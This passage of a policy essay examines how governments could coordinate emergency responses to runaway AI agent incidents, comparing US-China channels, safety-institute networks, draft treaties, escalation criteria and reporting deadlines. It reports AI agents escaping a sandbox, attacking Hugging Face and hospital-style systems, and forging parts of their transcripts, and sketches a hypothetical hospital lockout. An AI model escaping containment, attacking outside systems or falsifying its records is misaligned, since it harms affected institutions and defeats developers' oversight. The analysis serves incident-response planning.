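The November meeting in Shenzhen does not seem to have settled these questions. President Xi used the meeting to call for closer contact and coordination on AI security risks, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The main result Bessent reported was the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue as a way for the two countries to notify each other of threats, but does not mention staff, a threshold or an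 opening date for a channel.

A government can warn others only about what it knows. In July, OpenAI took nine days to find out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the US government would have had no warning to send during the attack. The channel also excludes all other countries, so Kenya could not use it if an American company's agents attacked Kenyan hospitals from a data centre in China.

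The channel may be more useful for preventing a war than for stopping an agent. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A quick message could help if the other government believed it.

Whether the United States and China believe each other in a crisis depends on earlier contact, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly. Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen it but have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Military officials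 from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better crisis communication. New American limits on chip exports could still strain relations, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warns. If a channel closes during political disputes, the two governments would be unable to use it when they distrust each other most.

### Shared data and ready-made treaties

Just Security's article on Grok proposes a standing Rapid Response Network of government AI safety institutes. Its members would include the institutes of Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, as well as China. Members would have to share data on any cross-border AI harm within one to two days.

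Despite its name, the network would send data, not people. Its deadline would have been a large improvement in the Medicare case, where Australia waited weeks for OpenAI's notice, but it would have been too long to help contain the attack on Hugging Face.

The article also proposes notification agreements between governments, which it suggests could take effect within months. When one country's regulator reported a serious harm, the others would have a legal duty to respond "within their domestic capabilities". The agreements could set a minimum response that every member is able to give. The duty to respond goes beyond notification, but a state with no law for disconnecting a customer's machines would not have to pass one.

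In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) suggest that ambitious agreements may become possible only after an AI crisis. They want governments to draft treaties now and keep them ready. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which reduces the use of certain greenhouse gases. The American-led draft existed for years before governments were willing to adopt it.

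These ready-made agreements would consist of modules, so that governments could choose the parts that fit the crisis. Crossing a "red line", meaning a risk that the states had agreed not to accept, would activate particular measures. A treaty that is still unsigned when an incident begins cannot contain an AI agent that same night, but it could shape the response to the next incident. As a quicker option, the paper proposes that existing organisations, such as UN offices, adopt emergency procedures within their mandates, which would not require a new treaty.

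The same paper proposes cross-border rapid-response teams of technical experts who would diagnose the threat, help to contain it and coordinate between governments. Wilkinson and colleagues would start with allies that already share intelligence and would base the teams in the international network of AI safety institutes. This is the closest proposal to a real response team, and it is practical because the institutes already test models together. It gives the teams no right to enter a site, so they would depend on the host state's powers. The paper proposes that governments create such powers at home, including powers to demand data rapidly and to limit an AI system's operation temporarily. These powers would take effect automatically when defined conditions occur, and courts would supervise their use.

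In their study for RAND, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend a shared definition, regular exercises at AI companies, tracking of computing resources, and containment measures that developers can apply quickly. They also ask governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who disclose dangers. If an operator stays silent, a protected engineer could tell the authorities which machines the agent is using, so nobody would need to enter the building to find out.

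### A call for an institution, and a draft treaty

Twenty-two leaders had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* when the President of Finland published it in September 2026. They represent the European Commission and 20 countries, including Norway, Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them, though the call remains open to new signatures.

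The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It would call a meeting when a model became powerful enough, whether or not the model had harmed anybody. The leaders do not mention emergency entry, and "enable verification" could mean anything from checking documents to inspecting computers.

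The most intrusive plan is the 2025 draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research. It would track AI chips, check how their owners use them, and carry out challenge inspections of suspicious sites. Its "Protective Actions" could extend to sabotage and military attack. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

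The draft's inspections are meant to catch forbidden AI development, so they would not automatically cover an emergency. Suppose a company runs a permitted model in a registered data centre and its AI agents attack a hospital. Perhaps nobody has broken the limits on training, and the inspectors might have no reason to come. But the coalition's records of chips and data centres would help responders find the machines, which is often the first difficulty.

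The table includes only what each plan specifies. None of those that would send people promises a time of arrival.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Powers on site | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | An "incident", still undefined | The government that sends the warning | Prompt, with no stated deadline | None | The sending government's |
| Network of safety institutes | AI harm that crosses a border | The institutes, under a binding commitment | Data within 24 to 48 hours | None | Governments', when they join; the operator's for data that no law can compel |
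| Notification agreements | A regulator finds a serious harm | Each government chooses its own response | No stated deadline | Whatever national law already allows | Governments', when they join |
| Chatham House paper: ready-made agreements | Red lines agreed beforehand | The governments that activate the agreement | Quick only if states have already approved it | Depends on the modules | Each participating state's |
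| Chatham House paper: allied teams | An AI crisis | Participating governments | No stated deadline | Advice and technical help | The host state's, and the operator's unless national law overrides it |
| RAND recommendations | Thresholds still to be set | Developers and their own governments | Rapid, with no figure | The developer's own containment measures | No foreign team involved |
| Institution in the September call | A model crosses a capability threshold | UN members | No stated deadline | "Verification", undefined | Member states' |
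| MIRI draft agreement | Suspected breach of the limits on AI development | The coalition | Continuous monitoring, with inspections on suspicion | Inspection; "Protective Actions" if that fails | Member states', in advance |

The US–China channel and the network of safety institutes provide only for notification. Arrangements that go further either rely on powers the host state already has or require it to join a treaty first.

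### Which incidents deserve an international response?

Any of these arrangements needs a rule for deciding when an incident is serious enough. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote one and tried it on ten cases. They began with 27 factors from AI law, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria. Somebody assessing an incident would take them in order:

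1. Cause. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how certain is that?
2. Scope. Does existing law exclude this kind of incident, for instance because it is military?
3. Immediate danger. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the system? Any of these leads straight to an international response, even if nobody has confirmed harm.
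4. Pattern. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. Harm. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Spread. Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. Permanence. Does lasting damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss. Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

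There are three possible results. "Escalate" means countries coordinate a response, "alert" means they share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

Five of the ten cases were rated "escalate": an espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's coding agent, the sexualised images from Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian-funded influence campaign, and an operation that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data. Two produced alerts: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its work. The other three were discarded: an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

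The method worked best for severe incidents with a clear beginning and an obvious AI cause, such as the espionage campaign. The pattern criterion caught cases that the other criteria would have missed. For example, Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour at its peak, but no single image would have justified an international response.

Gomez and colleagues say that the Grok and chatbot cases escalated because their combined harm passed the severity test, which requires level 4. They also say that neither case reached level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's measurable descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the method has no way to combine these scores. The "escalate" result therefore seems to rest more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale.

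The test was also small, and the people who wrote the criteria applied them. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and suggest trying the criteria in exercises with several organisations. The bigger gap for a response team is that only one case involved an agent apparently acting on its own. That case produced only an alert, although loss of developer control is on the list for immediate escalation. Nobody had identified the agent's operator, so it would have been hard to tell whether anyone had lost control of the agent or had told it to act as it did.

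The criteria were written before the attack on Hugging Face, but they fit it well. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox days before they reached Hugging Face's servers, and that loss of control would have been enough to escalate the case, even without any damage. But the evidence was in OpenAI's network, and its staff had not recognised it. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers usually see a danger first but have the least institutional incentive to report it.

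They identify four weaknesses in existing rules, especially the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models:

- Most triggers require confirmed harm. A developer that discovers the theft of its model's weights may never see what the thief does with them.
- The rules assess incidents one by one, so many small harms with a common cause can escape them.
- Some thresholds are difficult to test in a hurry. An engineer at 3 a.m. cannot easily decide whether an incident infringes EU laws that protect fundamental rights. California has numerical limits for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but these leave out moderately serious cases.
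- The rules expect an event with a beginning and an end. They fit poorly with continuing harms, such as a chatbot's effects on vulnerable users.

The last of these matters least to an emergency team, which can do little about a condition that lasts for months. The requirement that harm be confirmed matters most. Gomez and colleagues point to the WHO's rules, under which a government must report even a single case of smallpox. AI rules could likewise require a report of a single agent outside its permitted network.

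*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) adds that even a good trigger is useless if the person applying it lacks the necessary data. It recommends choosing measurable substitutes for legal concepts before an incident. For example, an assessor might check a log to see whether an agent has logged in to a machine outside the test.

### How do reporting deadlines compare with an incident?

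AI companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show they comply with the AI Act. The Code sets deadlines for a first report after a company learns its model was involved in a serious incident. California's SB 53 sets legally binding reporting deadlines for developers of the most advanced models.

| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
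|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the escape of weights | 5 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | EU AI Office |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
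| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |

Even the shortest deadline is almost twice the time the agents needed to take over groups of Hugging Face's servers. It also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI discovered its part in that attack a week after the attack had ended.

If these rules had applied to the Medicare break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it at least two weeks before Australia received its notice on 10 September. OpenAI had a record of the break-in by 12 August, so a five-day limit would have ended by 17 August and a 15-day limit by 27 August. But the reports would have gone to Brussels and Sacramento, and neither set of rules requires the company to tell the affected party or its government.

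SB 53 also probably would not have covered either break-in, since most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires harm. The definition does include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents forged small parts of their transcripts, so a regulator might have relied on this provision. But the law excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test counts.

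An emergency arrangement needs a much shorter deadline for the first notice. The operator could have an hour to report that an agent is out of bounds, which outside addresses it has contacted, and whether it is still running. The explanation can wait for the longer deadlines. These first notices would often be wrong or incomplete, so regulators would have to avoid punishing honest mistakes. Otherwise lawyers would want to check every notice, and operators would miss the one-hour deadline.

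### What the members have to settle beforehand

The members first need to agree on which events always justify a call, or one country will treat a call as an emergency while another files it with ordinary complaints. A short list would be enough, even if their AI laws differ. It could include an agent that attacks an outside system or model weights that turn up on an unknown machine.

Each country needs a contact point that answers day and night. The person on duty must either have the power to order an isolation or be able to reach someone with that power within minutes. A contact point that can only forward messages does not reduce the delay. Each contact point also needs a second communication route in case the agent has disrupted email or telephone networks, and a way to verify callers, since AI can imitate a minister's voice.

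The members could agree on a standard first package of evidence containing the addresses involved, exact times in a common time zone, a sample of the logs, and a statement of how sure the investigators are. A government could fabricate an attack to have a rival's customer disconnected, so the host state could compare the package with its own traffic records. Requiring the requesting state to pay for the damage if its evidence was false would discourage such fabrication.

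Secrets are easier to protect if the members share information in stages. To isolate a machine, the host state needs its address and a reason, but not patients' names or the model's weights. Investigators may later need the full logs, which they could examine at the site on a computer with no outside connection. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymous or combined reports where competition keeps companies from sharing details. These would be useful for learning about patterns but not for finding an agent that is still running.

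Joint exercises show whether these arrangements work. Many countries already hold tabletop exercises, which are useful for ministers. An AI arrangement also needs unannounced calls at night that require the duty officer to get a harmless test machine disconnected. Members could publish how long each country took, which would make it hard for a government that regularly needed nine hours to claim that it was ready.

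### Seventy-two hours in the hospital case

Suppose a company from State A rents computers in State B, and at 10 p.m. on Friday its runaway agents break into hospital systems in State C and lock the hospitals out of patient records. C's investigators trace the agents by 8 a.m. on Saturday, but the company does not answer the phone. What happens over the rest of the weekend would differ under each of three designs.

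- Response on request: a trained team is ready, but each state decides whether to invite it.
- Advance consent: B's law and the data centre's licence require isolation at short notice. The data centre may rent machines only to customers who have accepted this in their contracts.
- An international body: B has joined a treaty under which a panel of officials can order it to isolate machines and admit a team.

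The times after hour 10 are estimates and assume that nobody makes a serious mistake.

| Hour | Response on request | Advance consent | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Saturday, 8 a.m.) | C asks the team for help and sends its evidence to B | C sends its evidence to B's contact point | C sends its evidence to the panel |
| 12 | The team starts helping C over the internet | B's duty officer orders the data centre to isolate the machines | The panel questions B and checks the evidence |
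| 14 | B promises to look into the matter next week | The machines are offline but still switched on | The panel is still deliberating |
| 18 | C asks A to give the company an order | B's officers secure the machines and ask for the team | The panel orders B to isolate the machines and admit the team |
| 36 (Sunday, 10 a.m.) | The team is at work in C's hospitals | The team copies logs in B under local supervision | The team copies logs if B obeys, and waits outside the country if B refuses |
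| 48 | The agents are still running in B | The logs reveal a copy in State D, which has no such law | If B still refuses, the panel declares it in breach |
| 72 (Monday, 10 p.m.) | B's officials have had one working day to consider an invitation | The team waits for D's answer | Member governments discuss penalties |

None of the designs helps much in the first ten hours, when C does not yet know where the agents are. Requiring the company to report within an hour could shorten that time, but only if the company had noticed the incident.

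Under response on request, the team can quickly help C by finding back doors, advising which systems to take offline and preparing the evidence for B. But it can't act at the data centre until B invites it. A might get around this by ordering the company to stop its agents, if A has a suitable law and can reach a director on a Saturday.

Advance consent could have the machines offline 14 hours after the break-in and four hours after C's message, but that would not unlock the patient records. If the agents encrypted them, the key may be in the memory of the machines in B, so the data centre has to leave the machines switched on until the team has copied it. The arrangement does not work once the agents have reached a country that has no such law. It could also fail earlier if B's duty officer doubts the evidence, or if a minister tells the officer to leave an important company alone. C could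 then only ask B to act, though B's own courts might order the government to follow its law.

When things go well, the international body is slower than advance consent because a panel has to decide before B acts. It is most useful when B and C are in dispute. If B suspects that C has invented the attack, an outside panel can examine the evidence, and B would find its ruling harder to dismiss than a neighbour's accusation. But the body has no police, so if B refuses to obey, the team can't get in, like inspectors whom a government turns away. By hour 72, the members are discussing what to do about B instead of stopping the agents.

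The three designs could work together. The first design's team could help the hospitals while B isolates the machines under its own law, and the panel would have to act only if B refused. This would also keep the international body out of most incidents, which might make joining it less alarming.

### Objections to the three designs

Critics of response on request can point out that on Monday night the agents are still running and B has not violated the arrangement. Better preparation would not solve this, because B is withholding a decision. Response on request would still suit the incidents of 2026 better than the invented case, because Hugging Face would have welcomed help tracing the attack and OpenAI cooperated once it knew what had happened. It also needs no new treaty, so governments could start with it while they debate the other arrangements.

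The main worry about advance consent is that operators would move to countries without such rules, or report fewer incidents. A small company with a few hundred rented machines can move easily, sometimes changing provider in an afternoon, but moving is much harder for a company that depends on a purpose-built site with its own power supply. Host states could make moving less attractive by adopting the same rules together. The United States could also require isolation powers wherever it allows the sale of its best chips, since its export rules already apply to data centres abroad. The current administration's dislike of international regulation makes this unlikely for now.

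The reporting problem may be worse, because an operator that fears a team will be sent in has a reason to hide an incident. A partial answer is the no-blame principle that aviation investigators follow when they examine near misses, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a model. An operator that reports within the hour could carry out the isolation itself and receive the team afterwards, while one that hides an incident would face forced entry and a heavy fine. C could also trigger the response based on the hospitals' own records, but this would miss incidents that only the operator can see.

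The great powers will probably not join an international body. President Trump has rejected international AI regulation. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry internationally. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told readers of The Straits Times not to expect an AI arms-control treaty in the foreseeable future.

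A body without the great powers could still be useful. Ireland, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all host large data centres, and their leaders or foreign ministers signed the September call. If they gave a panel the power to order isolation in their territory, that power would cover the machines that American and Chinese companies rent there. In the hospital case, whether B has joined matters more than whether A has. But many of the largest AI systems run in the United States and China, where the body would have no authority.

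Some hope that a disaster would change the great powers' minds. Wilkinson and colleagues show that the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger rules for banks, but that Covid-19 led to quarrels over blame and competition for vaccines. They found that cooperation came more easily when a crisis hurt all the major powers alike and its cause was clear. If a runaway AI agent from a company in one major power damaged only a rival power, and the rival suspected an attack, the incident would meet neither condition.
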